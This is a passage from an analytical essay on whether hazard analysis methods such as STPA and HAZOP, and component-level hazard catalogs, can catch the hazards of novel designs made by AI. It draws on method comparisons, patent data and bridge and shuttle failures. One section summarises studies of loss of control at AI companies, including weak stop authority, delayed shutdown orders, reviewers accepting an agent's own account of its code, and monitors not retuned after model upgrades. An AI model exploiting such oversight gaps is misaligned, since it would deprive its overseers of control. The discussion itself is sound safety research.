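Leveson's case for looking for hazards in advance assumes that engineers know and have documented the structure of what they built. An AI-made design might meet this condition, so novelty alone does not prevent the analysis. If an AI had invented the home battery and supplied clear drawings, people could still identify the pump, the sensor and the switch, and apply both methods, even if they could never have invented the chemistry.

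The methods lose much of their value when people can build a design but cannot explain it. Suppose an AI designs a solid panel that cools a room, but nobody understands how it works. A HAZOP team could not divide the inside of the panel into sections, because it could not say what each section is supposed to do. The team would therefore have no intended functions to modify with guide words such as "less" or "reverse".

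By the handbook's minimum, STPA needs only one controller, one command and one controlled process, so a team could treat the panel as a single process and analyze the switch on the wall. They could ask what happens if someone leaves the panel on for a month, or switches it off and on every minute. These are useful questions, and people could test both. But without a model to derive the consequences from, they would learn only about the conditions they tested, for as long as the tests lasted. They could ask the AI for a model, but then the analysis would be only as good as the AI's explanation.

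General laws of physics would still narrow the possibilities. The heat the panel removes from the room has to go somewhere, so even without understanding the mechanism, the team would know to look for a hot surface or a store of energy. But they could not work out from such laws whether the dust the panel sheds is harmful to breathe.

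## How much hazard analysis methods find

HAZOP and STPA let a team find hazards that have never caused an accident. To replace a hazard catalog, they would also have to reveal most of the hazards that matter.

Leveson and Thomas write that many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods, including FMEA, HAZOP and fault tree analysis. In all of them, they say, STPA found every cause that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. In some cases there had been an accident that nobody had told the analysts about, and only STPA found its cause. They add that STPA took much less time and far fewer resources. Slides from AVIATE (2024), at the University of Illinois, describe methods built on the same theory as "orders of magnitude less expensive."

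The handbook supports these claims with a footnote referring to presentations at STPA workshops at MIT, where Leveson works. Presentations can report careful research, but the footnote leaves out who the analysts were, how long they worked, and who decided whether two teams had found the same cause.

### An experiment with 21 students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analyzed the software of three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a collision avoidance system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Each group used a different method on each system, and together the groups applied every method to every system.

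For each method, a group had two hours of training and then two hours for the analysis. The members wrote safety requirements for the software, such as a rule that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving, and then merged their lists into one. The table gives the average results.

| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of all reported types of requirement | Minutes taken |
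|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.231 | 0.400 | 88 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.633 | 94 |
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.700 | 116 |

The students also rated how applicable, understandable and easy to use each method was. The next table gives the p-value for each comparison. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equal. The experimenters counted values below 0.05 as significant.

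| | Fault tree vs. FMEA | Fault tree vs. STPA | FMEA vs. STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness (requirements found) | 0.044 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Time taken | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Applicability | 0.090 | 0.185 | 0.003 |
| Understandability | 0.675 | 0.347 | 0.176 |
| Ease of use | 0.707 | 0.137 | 0.064 |

STPA produced the most requirements, which supports the first part of the handbook's claim. It also took 22 minutes longer than FMEA and 28 minutes longer than fault tree analysis, which conflicts with the claim about cost, at least for beginners. The conflict is smaller if cost means time per requirement. Dividing each method's minutes by its share of the reported requirements gives about 2.6 minutes per 1% for STPA, 2.9 for FMEA and 3.8 for fault tree analysis. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more with extra time.

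The study had 21 participants, but they worked in groups that each handed in one list per task, so each average comes from only three lists. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and professionals might do better with the methods they use every day. Counting requirements also gives a trivial one the same weight as one that would prevent a fatal accident.

The experimenters call the first column of results "recall", which usually means the share of existing items that a search finds. Here it means a share of only the requirements that the students reported, and the three averages add up to exactly 1, as shares of one total do. The numbers would be the same even if every group had overlooked the same deadly flaw.

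### A comparison that found little difference

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compares a new FMEA with a 2014 STPA of the same system, which warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. It concludes that the two methods "deliver similar analysis results." The paper appeared about three months before the handbook, and its conclusion fits poorly with the statement that STPA found many more causes in every evaluation.

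The FMEA in this comparison covered software defects, timing problems and faulty communication between parts as well as broken hardware, which may explain part of the difference from the Stuttgart experiment. An FMEA that covers only broken hardware would leave much more for STPA to add. The comparison was qualitative and covered one system, so it does not refute the experiment's result, but it suggests that STPA's advantage depends on how thoroughly a team applies FMEA.

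### Trials in the nuclear industry

Nuclear plants have been replacing simple electrical controls with digital ones, whose software can go wrong in unfamiliar ways. In 2013 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for the electricity industry, published a comparison of methods for analyzing such controls. The methods included FMEA, fault tree analysis, HAZOP and STPA, according to the Idaho National Laboratory (INL). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that speakers at a later presentation of this work compared six approaches and concluded that no single one was sufficient.

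That conclusion does not necessarily mean that STPA missed hazards the other methods found. EPRI's later work also judged methods by whether they could rank risks, which STPA does not do on its own (Williams and Clark, 2019, *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*).

The handbook's claim about undisclosed accidents may come partly from another EPRI project. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describe a "blind study" of a high pressure coolant injection system, which pumps water into a reactor in an emergency. The study tested which methods could identify an accident. Such a test is more informative than a count of requirements because the analysts' findings can be checked against an accident they cannot influence.

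However, one accident provides only one trial of a method. A method that succeeds in its only trial could still have a true success rate as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. Five successes in five trials would raise that lower bound to about 55%, because 0.55⁵ is roughly 0.05.

*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial, in which 59 NRC staff members, including inspectors, engineers and managers, learned the method. In workshops, random groups of two to eight received descriptions of two real systems from the nuclear industry. Each system contained flaws that professional teams had overlooked and that had led to real events. The organizers did not tell the groups this, but every group found real flaws.

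This is good evidence that people with modest training can use STPA to find hazards that experienced teams have missed. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because the organizers chose systems on which the older methods had already failed. Suppose FMEA teams catch 90 of 100 flaws, and STPA teams catch 80, including the ten that FMEA missed. In a trial limited to those ten flaws, STPA would score 100% and FMEA would score zero.

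The trial also had no comparison group that spent the same time reading the same descriptions without STPA. Fresh readers who know they are looking for flaws might find some with any method. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, so it would be useful for people with no stake in the method to repeat the trial.

### Why 256 is not seven times 36

Williams and Clark used a method that combines STPA with fault trees to analyze an imaginary but realistic system that supplies water to a reactor's two steam generators. The harmful event was the loss of both generators. An ordinary fault tree gave 36 cut sets, which are combinations of faults that together cause the event. Adding the unsafe control actions from STPA raised the total to 256.

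Of these, 36 involved only hardware failures, 120 combined a hardware failure with an unsafe control action, and 100 involved only unsafe control actions. The numbers fit a simple pattern. If each generator has 6 hardware faults that can stop it, there are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to lose both. If STPA adds 10 unsafe control actions for each generator, there are 16 ways to lose each one:

16 × 16 = 256

On this reading, the analysts found 10 new causes for each generator beyond the original 6. That is a real gain, but the list of causes is less than three times as long, whereas the number of combinations is seven times as large. The analysts also still had to work out how each unsafe control action could occur. Counts of scenarios, combinations or requirements can therefore give very different impressions of the same analysis.

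### An analysis of missile defense

One of the first uses of STPA on a real system was an assessment of the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, which combined radars, command centers and interceptor missiles from separate programs. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes the work, using a fictional interceptor system for its examples. The hazard was the accidental launch of an interceptor.

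In one example, the software permits firing only while it is following an active radar track. Operators choose the rules for declaring a track inactive and can switch off all of them. If they do, old tracks stay active forever, and a mistaken command could enable the launch station when there is nothing to shoot at. In another example, the crew tests the system with a simulated missile. If someone connects a live missile, the control software takes a short time to register the change, and a test command sent during that delay could reach the live missile.

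Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, adds a third scenario. The commands to enable and disable firing travel on separate channels, so a delay could make them arrive in the wrong order. The launch station would then treat firing as still permitted.

The separate programs already had their own safety efforts, so the examples support the view that STPA is good at finding dangerous interactions between familiar parts. The analysts started from the program's existing list of hazards, which they did not expect to add to so late in development, and found new ways for a known hazard to occur. The examples do not show that STPA found new hazards.

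Advocates of STPA have said that the findings delayed deployment by six months. Pereira and colleagues mention no delay and do not say how many flaws they found. Even a confirmed delay would show only that the flaws were serious, not how many others remained.

### Analyses of AI companies

Most of these studies concern systems that engineers have built for decades. AI systems are a better test of what the methods can do without a long accident record, but researchers have only begun to apply the methods to AI.

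Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analyzed an imaginary AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They based the company on public documents from real developers. The paper defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They noted that no one could estimate the probability of a catastrophe from past cases, because there had been none.

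The study used three related methods. The first, which looks for gaps in early plans, found about 50 missing or inconsistent elements in the published rules. For example, the rules called for pausing or restricting the AI in some situations without naming anyone to do it. They named someone who could expand the AI's use, but nobody who could reduce it.

STPA found eight hazards and a set of unsafe control actions. In one of these actions, the safety team orders the agent to stop only after the agent has done damage. The order could come late even if everyone follows the rules, because a warning sits in a queue or the company's approval process is slow.

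The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to study how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into an accident. It produced four such patterns. In one, human reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they tend to confirm what the agent says it did instead of judging the code independently. In another, the company upgrades the model overnight but keeps the monitoring rules it tuned for the old one.

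Carlucci and colleagues argue that tests of the model alone would not have revealed these problems. That is plausible, because the problems lie in the company, not the model. A harder test would compare the method's findings with those of an experienced manager who read the same documents for the same length of time without a formal method. Late warnings and unassigned responsibilities are familiar problems in other industries, so a general hazard catalog might have suggested both.

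The findings are also unconfirmed. A rule that is missing from public documents may exist inside a company, and nobody has checked whether the hazards occur in practice. The researchers discarded one FRAM pattern as unrealistic and another as an ordinary software quality problem. They used language models to suggest some scenarios, and warn that this may have skewed the results and does not guarantee full coverage.

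Other researchers have adapted STPA to make AI hazards easier to find. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) offers guidelines for applying it to systems that use machine learning, and includes losses other than death and physical damage. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses it to map how public bodies oversee algorithms. In one example, officials trust an opaque system too much and fail to act when it makes an error, and a citizen loses eligibility for benefits.

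*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contains a set of prompts about how AI could weaken each part of a control system, including its sensors and its internal record of the world. The researchers tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The prompts amount to a general hazard catalog, which the researchers compiled mostly by reasoning about how AI differs from ordinary controllers.

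They do not address whether an AI's goals match what people want, and they leave systems that modify their own training to future work. They call it an open question whether the approach would work for artificial general intelligence, and say there can be no evidence yet. So far, STPA has produced plausible hazards for the organizations around AI, where the structure is fairly familiar, but it has been less useful for the parts of AI that are least like earlier technology.

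### The missing denominator

For the argument about novel designs, the most important number is:

coverage = hazards found / hazards that exist

Almost every study counts the hazards a method finds, but almost none establishes how many the design has. Suppose an STPA team finds 44 hazards in a design and an FMEA team finds 33 of the same ones. STPA is clearly better, but the comparison would be the same whether the design has 50 hazards or 500. If it has 50, the STPA team has missed 6, and people might reasonably approve the design after some further checks. If it has 500, the team has missed 456.

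A regulator faces the same problem when a company submits an analysis. Rebstock (2022), in *Hazard Analysis*, a report for the NRC, describes modern hazard analysis as a formal way to generate questions about a system. Nothing guarantees that the questions are complete or the answers correct. Rebstock found plenty of guidance on how to do an analysis but few published criteria for reviewing one. Still, the report says that hazard analysis may be the only way to gain adequate assurance about digital systems of more than trivial complexity.

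Pereira and colleagues count it as an advantage of STPA that an assessment is complete once the team has examined every control action. This criterion gives the team a stopping point, but it does not measure how much the team has missed.

### What agreement between teams can show

Two teams that analyze the same design separately can estimate the missing denominator. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If the first team finds *a* hazards, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, then:

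total hazards ≈ a × b / m

Suppose the teams find 40 and 30 hazards, with 24 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together the teams have found 46 different hazards, so about four remain to be found. Like the estimate from failure records, this one extrapolates from what people have observed.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Neither is likely for a radical design. Suppose a new battery has 60 hazards, of which any competent team would find 40, while the other 20 depend on chemistry that nobody knows. Both teams list the same 40. The formula then estimates a total of 40 × 40 / 40 = 40 hazards and misses the other 20, so strong agreement can mean either that the teams found everything or that they missed the same hazards.

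Disagreement is easier to interpret because, if the extra hazards are real, at least one list is incomplete. There is little evidence on how much STPA teams disagree. In the NRC trial, groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw different diagrams and find different hazards, which they regard as normal for methods that depend on judgment.

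Using several teams helps a great deal if they miss different hazards by chance. If three independent teams each have a 60% chance of finding a given hazard, there is a 94% chance that at least one will find it. But adding teams doesn't help with a hazard that none of them could recognize.

### A better test for novel designs

A good test would use designs that were radical when new and have since been in service for decades, chosen without regard to whether they later caused harm. Teams would receive only the information available before each design entered service. No team member could know a design's history, which would rule out famous cases such as the Comet.

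The organizers would randomly assign several teams to each method and give them equal time. Some teams would use only a general hazard catalog, and others would use no formal method. Independent judges would compare each team's list with the hazards that later appeared, giving more weight to the serious ones.

The judges would need to record whether a team listed each hazard and what it then did about it, since a team can list a hazard and then dismiss it, as the Mars Polar Lander's engineers did. They would also count false alarms, because a team could list hundreds of vague dangers and be right about a few by luck.

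The same test should include normal designs. If teams found 90% of the hazards that later appeared in normal designs and 85% of those in radical ones, the lack of a specific catalog would matter little, but it would matter a lot if they found only 30% in radical designs. None of the studies above measured this difference.

The test would have to be large. If a method found 16 of 20 hazards, its true coverage could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%. If it found 80 of 100, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%. Collecting 100 serious hazards would require many designs, and hazards from the same design would add less information because they are likely to share causes.

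Even this test would leave out hazards that nobody had discovered yet, such as the damage from CFCs, which was still unknown in 1970. Planting flaws in a design would give an exact total to measure against, but that total would include only flaws that somebody had been able to imagine.

Researchers can also test a method by publishing its analysis of a new design before the design enters service and comparing it with what happens later, so that hindsight can't influence the list of hazards. Carlucci and colleagues have published hazards that others could compare with future incidents at AI companies, if the companies reported those incidents in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the analysis had anticipated them.

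## Whether familiar parts make a new design checkable

A design can be radical as a whole and still consist mostly of parts that engineers have used for decades. This supports a reply to the argument's third premise, that the most valuable AI designs will be unlike earlier artifacts. If most inventions recombine existing components, materials or methods, checkers can look up the hazards of each element even when nobody has built the whole before. How much this helps depends on how often inventions are recombinations, and on how many hazards come from the individual elements rather than their interactions.

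### Inventions as combinations

In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, the economist W. Brian Arthur argues that inventors always build new technologies from existing ones, and that these can then become building blocks for others. One of his examples is the triode, a vacuum tube with three electrodes. Lee de Forest made it in the early 1900s, hoping to amplify radio signals, but it could not do this by itself. In 1911 and 1912, several engineers, including de Forest, combined it with other circuit components to make a working amplifier. A slightly different combination of the triode with coils, capacitors and resistors produced pure radio waves, which made modern transmitters possible. Engineers also used the triode as a switch, wired these switches into logic circuits, and built early computers from those circuits.

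The builders of those computers could have borrowed much of their hazard catalog from radio, since triodes run hot, use dangerous voltages and break. But no list of the triode's hazards would have included the harms that computers later made possible, such as the radiation overdoses caused by the Therac-25's software.

Penicillin looks like an exception to the theory because a mold makes it. Arthur replies that turning it into a treatment took existing methods for isolating, purifying and producing it. On this account the theory still holds, but it is less useful for checking a new design for hazards, because chemists could know every hazard of their purification equipment without learning that penicillin causes severe allergic reactions in some patients.

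In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, Arthur adds that inventors sometimes use a phenomenon for the first time, as with radar, which depends on metal reflecting radio waves. They need existing equipment to do this, but they have no record of what else the phenomenon might do. Satellite navigation is easier to check because it combines satellites, atomic clocks, radios and computer chips, which engineers had all used before.

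### What the patent record shows

In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) looked for recombination in US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners give each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. The code 505/160, for example, combines class 505, superconductor technology, with a subclass for using it above 30 kelvin in measuring or testing devices. There are about 161,000 codes in 474 classes. The Santa Fe Institute's *The language of invention* (2015) compares the codes to words and an invention to a phrase.

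If an earlier patent has the codes A and B, a new patent with the same two codes reuses a combination. A patent with A and C introduces a new combination if both codes already exist but no earlier patent had exactly those two. An invention for which examiners have to create a code adds a new building block.

Youn and colleagues found that 77% of patents had at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%. About 60% of patents introduced a new combination of codes and about 40% reused an old one, a ratio that stayed nearly constant for almost 200 years. New codes appeared as fast as new patents until about 1870 and became much rarer afterward. These findings suggest that modern inventors mostly combine existing building blocks.

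However, the codes are an imperfect measure of building blocks. By the late nineteenth century, patents already covered about 150,000 of the codes in use today. If the codes were a fair count, all the building blocks invented since then, including transistors, lasers and nuclear reactors, would make up only the remaining 7%.

Part of the explanation is that examiners apply new codes to old patents. For example, nanotechnology became a class in 2004 but now includes a patent from the 1970s (Lafond and Kim, 2017, *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*). Lafond and Kim counted the main classes that existed at each date and found that the number grew steadily by about 2.4 a year, with no slowdown after 1870. They could not do this for the finer codes, so the slowdown in those may still be real.

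The codes also group inventions mainly by function. Lafond and Kim mention a subclass for dispensing liquids that contains both a water pistol and a holy water dispenser. Hazards often depend on how a device does its job, so an invention can fall under an old code and still have a new hazard. Refrigerators can cool food with either ammonia or Freon, but leaking ammonia can poison the household, while leaking Freon damages the ozone layer.

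Patents also do not cover whole artifacts. The Wright brothers' 1906 patent covered a way of controlling a flying machine, because US law does not allow a patent on an entire airplane. The data therefore omit the largest combinations, where many of the interactions occur.

The third premise is about the most valuable designs, but the patent figures count every invention equally. *Invention as a combinatorial process* does not address the value of inventions. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) calls the evidence that recombination produces breakthroughs increasingly mixed. It cites a study of 2,384 nanotechnology patents, which found that patents opening new topics came more often from work within one field than from combinations of distant fields. Lafond and Kim found that patents that examiners later reclassified received more citations than others. If citations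 indicate importance, important inventions are somewhat more likely than others to fit poorly into existing categories.

### Borrowing hazards part by part

Suppose a company designs the first home machine that folds and presses laundry. The machine has 20 standard parts, including an electric motor, an air cylinder that moves the folding arms, a heated plate and a lithium-ion battery. Nobody has an accident record for such a machine. But engineers know that a jammed motor can overheat, that an air cylinder can move after the power is off because it is still under pressure, and that a lithium-ion battery can catch fire if it gets too hot. The company can copy these hazards into its own catalog.

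Some entries also help with interactions. If an entry gives the battery's maximum safe temperature, an engineer can measure the temperature where the battery sits, whether the heat comes from the plate, the motor or the sun. With a complete set of such limits, the team could check each of the 20 parts against its surroundings instead of considering every pair.

The limits cover only hazards that past experience has revealed. Lint from the laundry could collect on the heated plate and catch fire, but a list for heated plates in other machines might not mention lint. Makers of clothes dryers know this hazard well, so the company could still get the entry from them if someone thought to ask.

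### When only the connections change

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied why successful companies often fail when a product changes in ways that seem minor. They distinguish knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of its architecture, which is how those components connect and affect one another. The table lists their four kinds of innovation and adds which parts of a hazard catalog would still apply after each.

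| Kind of innovation | Example | Entries that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental: better parts, same connections | A ceiling fan with a better blade | Nearly all |
| Modular: a part with a new working principle, same connections | A telephone with digital instead of analog dialing | Those for the other parts and most connections |
| Architectural: familiar parts, new connections | A portable fan from a maker of ceiling fans | Most of those for the parts |
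| Radical: new principles and new connections | Central air conditioning in place of a fan | Mainly the general ones |

A portable fan has blades similar to a ceiling fan's, but they spin within reach of a child's fingers, and the whole fan can fall over. Someone who knew everything about the blades and the motor could overlook both hazards.

Interactions between parts can also change when engineers replace a material. In the 1970s a carmaker designed a thinner, lighter engine hood using a new high-strength steel. The engineers used their traditional methods, but in tests the hood resonated with the engine's vibrations. They found that nobody quite knew why those methods had worked for ordinary steel. Nobody had needed a hazard catalog entry for this interaction while hoods were made of ordinary steel.

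Henderson and Clark's main case is Kasper Instruments, which made aligners, machines used to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. In Kasper's original aligners, a mask carrying the pattern touched the wafer during printing. A newer type left a small gap between the two to prevent damage, and print quality depended on keeping that gap exactly even. Kasper slightly modified its existing gap-setting mechanism, and when customers complained about accuracy, it mostly blamed their handling of the wafers. Its engineers examined a much better machine from Canon and said it was a copy of their own. They had not noticed Canon's redesigned gap mechanism because gap-setting had not mattered in the older machines.

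The study is about lost sales, not accidents, and Kasper also had manufacturing problems and frequent changes of management. Still, it shows that skilled engineers can examine a new arrangement of familiar parts and miss what is new about it. Henderson and Clark point out that a radical innovation usually looks radical, so people realize they have to learn, but they may think they already understand an architectural innovation. Familiar parts could therefore give someone checking a design false confidence that an existing hazard catalog is enough.

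### How many combinations there are to check

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. For n parts:

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

groups of three = n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6

The laundry machine's 20 parts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. One engineer who spent an hour on each would need about five working weeks for the pairs and more than half a year for the groups of three. A machine with 40 parts has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Even the 20 parts form more than a million combinations if groups of every size from two up are included.

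In practice most parts hardly affect each other. Herbert Simon, who studied complex systems, called a system nearly decomposable if its parts form groups with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. Albert and Siggelkow's *Architectural Search and Innovation* describes how later research applied this idea to products made of modules, which designers can improve largely one at a time.

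Modules also make checking easier. Suppose the laundry machine has four modules of five parts each. Each module contains 10 pairs of parts, for a total of 40, and the modules themselves form 6 more pairs. The engineer now has 46 pairs to check instead of 190.

This shortcut requires the interactions between modules to be weak enough to ignore or simple enough to check as a whole. Simon's example was a building in which heat passes easily between the cubicles in a room but slowly through the walls between rooms. After several hours the temperature is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms, and after several days it is nearly even throughout the building. Someone who measured only for the first few hours might conclude that the rooms do not affect one another. A short product test can miss slow interactions between modules in the same way.

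Modules that are separate in a diagram may also share a physical space, as a DC-10's hydraulic systems did when one explosion cut them. Software may also link them, as it linked the Mars Polar Lander's legs and engines.

Designers often have reasons to make parts interact more strongly. Albert and Siggelkow describe a 1973 disk drive in which IBM sealed the disks, motors and reading heads inside one dust-free housing. The heads could then move much closer to the disks, so each disk could hold much more data. Designers can also make parts interact less, as when programmers reorganized the Mozilla web browser into more separate modules so that outsiders could contribute more easily. A modular design is easier to check, but a designer who cares only about performance may have little reason to keep the parts separate.

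### Building an engine from tested parts

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman compared two ways of developing an engine. Makers of aircraft engines usually work from the bottom up. They test the materials, use what they learn to design and test parts such as bearings, and correct each part before assembling the engine. By then they have found most of the serious problems cheaply, and they understand the parts well enough to find the causes of the remaining failures.

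By Feynman's account, the builders of the shuttle's main engine worked from the top down, designing and assembling it all at once with relatively little study of its materials and components. When cracks appeared in a pump's turbine blades, the cause could have been flaws in the metal, the surrounding oxygen, the heat of starting and stopping, or vibration. Testing complete engines to separate these causes was extremely expensive, and each test might destroy an engine. Even after engineers understood a fault, they might have to redesign the whole engine to fix it.

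The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen of the problems that engineers had apparently solved appeared in the first half of that time and only three in the second. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so:

chance of a surprise per engine per mission ≈ 500 / 250,000 = 1 in 500

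NASA's management put the chance of failure from all causes at 1 in 100,000.

The main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and the disaster began with a seal in one of the booster rockets. Feynman's comparison also cannot separate the effects of the top-down method from those of novelty, since the engine produced more thrust for its weight than any before it. Some of its components had been tried before, though. A speaker who had worked in NASA's propulsion group traces the engine, in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, to research on high-pressure pumps and turbines in the mid-1960s.

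Turbine blades were a familiar part, but engineers had little experience with blades under the conditions inside this engine. A hazard catalog for a component therefore transfers best when the component's new surroundings resemble the old ones. Where they differ, engineers can test the part on a rig that reproduces the new conditions before they build the whole machine. They could also test the parts of an AI's design this way, even if the AI delivered a complete design.

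### Small steps and the bridges that fell

Designers can also limit unknown interactions by changing a trusted design only slightly each time, as jetliner makers do. Bridge builders also worked this way, with less reassuring results.

Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* reports that Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker, in a study published in 1977, examined 143 structural accidents and found a pattern in several famous bridge failures. Each bridge was of an established type, and its engineers had followed accepted methods. An effect that had mattered little in early bridges of that type became the main danger as bridges got larger, but engineers using the accepted methods still treated it as minor.

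| Bridge | Type | What brought it down |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | The beams buckled sideways and twisted |
| Tay, 1879 | Truss | Wind, among other causes |
| Quebec, 1907 | Cantilever | Members under compression buckled |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Suspension | Wind set the deck in motion |
| Milford Haven and West Gate, 1970 | Steel box girder | Small irregularities and welding stresses made the plates buckle |

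The Tacoma Narrows Bridge is the clearest case. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, which had opened nine years earlier. The Tacoma Narrows deck was also less than half as wide relative to its length. A light, flexible deck moves more easily in the wind.

The accepted design methods of the time did not account for such motion, although engineers had known of the general danger for more than a century. Wind had damaged suspension bridges as early as 1818. John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, reviewed such failures and added stiffening trusses and extra cables to his own bridges. These worked so well that by the 1900s designers had largely stopped thinking about wind-driven motion and gradually left out the trusses and cables, which seemed unnecessary. In the years before the Tacoma Narrows collapse, several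 suspension bridges began to move in the wind, and engineers added cables to some of them without fully understanding the cause.

Feynman describes a similar mistake before the Challenger disaster. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a booster seal to a depth of one-third of its radius. Tests had shown that a seal would survive damage three times as deep, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. Deck movement was the same kind of warning, even when it had not yet destroyed a bridge.

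An invented example shows how an effect can overtake another without any large step. Suppose that the main load on a type of bridge grows in proportion to its span, and a minor effect grows with the cube of the span. In the first bridge, the main load is 100 and the minor effect is 5. Each new bridge is 20% longer than the last:

after 8 steps: main load ≈ 430, minor effect ≈ 397

after 9 steps: main load ≈ 516, minor effect ≈ 687

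No single step looks reckless, and the first eight bridges after the original might all stand, which would make the ninth seem safer. An engineer could see the problem coming by measuring the minor effect on each bridge, but not by noting only that each bridge had stood.

Pedestrian bridges had a similar problem around 2000. People push slightly sideways as they walk, but the designers of London's Millennium Bridge assumed that walkers loaded it only vertically, according to the American Institute of Steel Construction (2006). When the bridge began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more, the engineer Henry Petroski explains in American Scientist (2004). Operators closed it three days after it opened. The Solferino footbridge in Paris had the same problem in 1999, although its builders had tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat chosen to reveal such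 weaknesses. Crowds had already made road bridges swing sideways in Auckland in 1975 and San Francisco in 1987, but footbridge designers generally dismissed these cases as anomalies.

The pattern depends on only a few bridges, not on all 143 accidents, and two of those bridges fit it imperfectly. None of the Tay Bridge's spans was longer than earlier ones, and the head of the inquiry called the bridge badly designed, built and maintained. The Quebec Bridge's chief engineer never visited the site. Sibly and Walker also noticed that the failures came about 30 years apart, which they admitted might be coincidence. Petroski used the interval to predict a major failure around 2000, probably of a bridge held up by straight cables from its towers. No such bridge fell, and he counted the swaying footbridges instead, so the prediction was too flexible to be much of a test.

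Because of this mechanism, which does not depend on the 30-year cycle, engineers need to check, at each step, the effects that earlier designers could safely ignore. They can do that only if someone remembers what those effects were. This does not mean that small steps are usually dangerous, since engineers have lengthened many bridges without trouble.

### From human inventors to AI

The patents in Youn and colleagues' study describe what people invented, but some of the reasons for recombination apply to any designer. At least at first, an AI's designs also have to be made from existing materials, with parts that existing machines can produce.

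Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak tested the idea with a program that generated logic circuits. It started with one simple circuit, wired copies together at random, and kept any result that met a need on a list. After about 250,000 steps it had built an 8-bit adder, which adds two numbers from 0 to 255. When Arthur and Polak removed the simpler needs from the list, the program no longer produced the complex circuits.

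The experiment supports the view that even a nonhuman designer needs building blocks. But the program made most of its own blocks, and people would have had no hazard catalog for them. This hardly matters for an adder, because a computer can try all 65,536 pairs of inputs, but nobody can test a new chemical process under every condition it might run under.

Human inventors also tend to combine things from nearby fields. Youn and colleagues found that in about half of recent patents with several technology codes, all the codes came from one class. Even for the breakthrough patent on recombinant DNA, 20 of the 24 codes came from a single class. Some combinations recur far more often than they would by chance, so engineers have had many chances to learn how those parts affect one another.

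Most possible combinations remain untried. About 161,000 codes can form roughly 13 billion pairs, while the United States has granted around 10 million patents. If every patent had introduced one new pair, inventors would have tried less than a thousandth of the possible pairs. Many of the untried pairs are useless, but an AI that has learned from the literature of every field has less reason than a human specialist to stay within one field. *The Variance Paradox* (2025) describes AI as a catalyst for recombination. If that is right, AI designs could fit Arthur's theory and still be hard to check, because they would join familiar parts in new combinations.

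The rate of novelty may also depend on who is inventing. *Inventing modern invention* (2024) argues that industrial research labs, which brought skilled inventors together in teams, led to an "explosion of novelty" in the United States. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly constant 60% in the other study, although the two may measure novelty differently. If reorganizing human inventors could have such an effect, switching to AI inventors might have a larger one.

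The patent record is therefore fairly good evidence that people would recognize many of the parts in an AI's design, but much weaker evidence that they would know how those parts affect one another. The designs AI systems have produced so far are more direct evidence on both points.

AI could also remove a protection that human engineers have had from building in small steps. Each new bridge stood in real wind before the next one went up, so engineers had warnings even when they ignored them. An AI could work through nine designs in a simulation, each with a span 20% longer than the last, and give people only the final one, with a span five times that of any bridge in service. If the simulation left out an effect that grows with size, the intermediate designs would not have revealed it, because nobody would have built them.

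## How far AI-made designs depart from familiar ones

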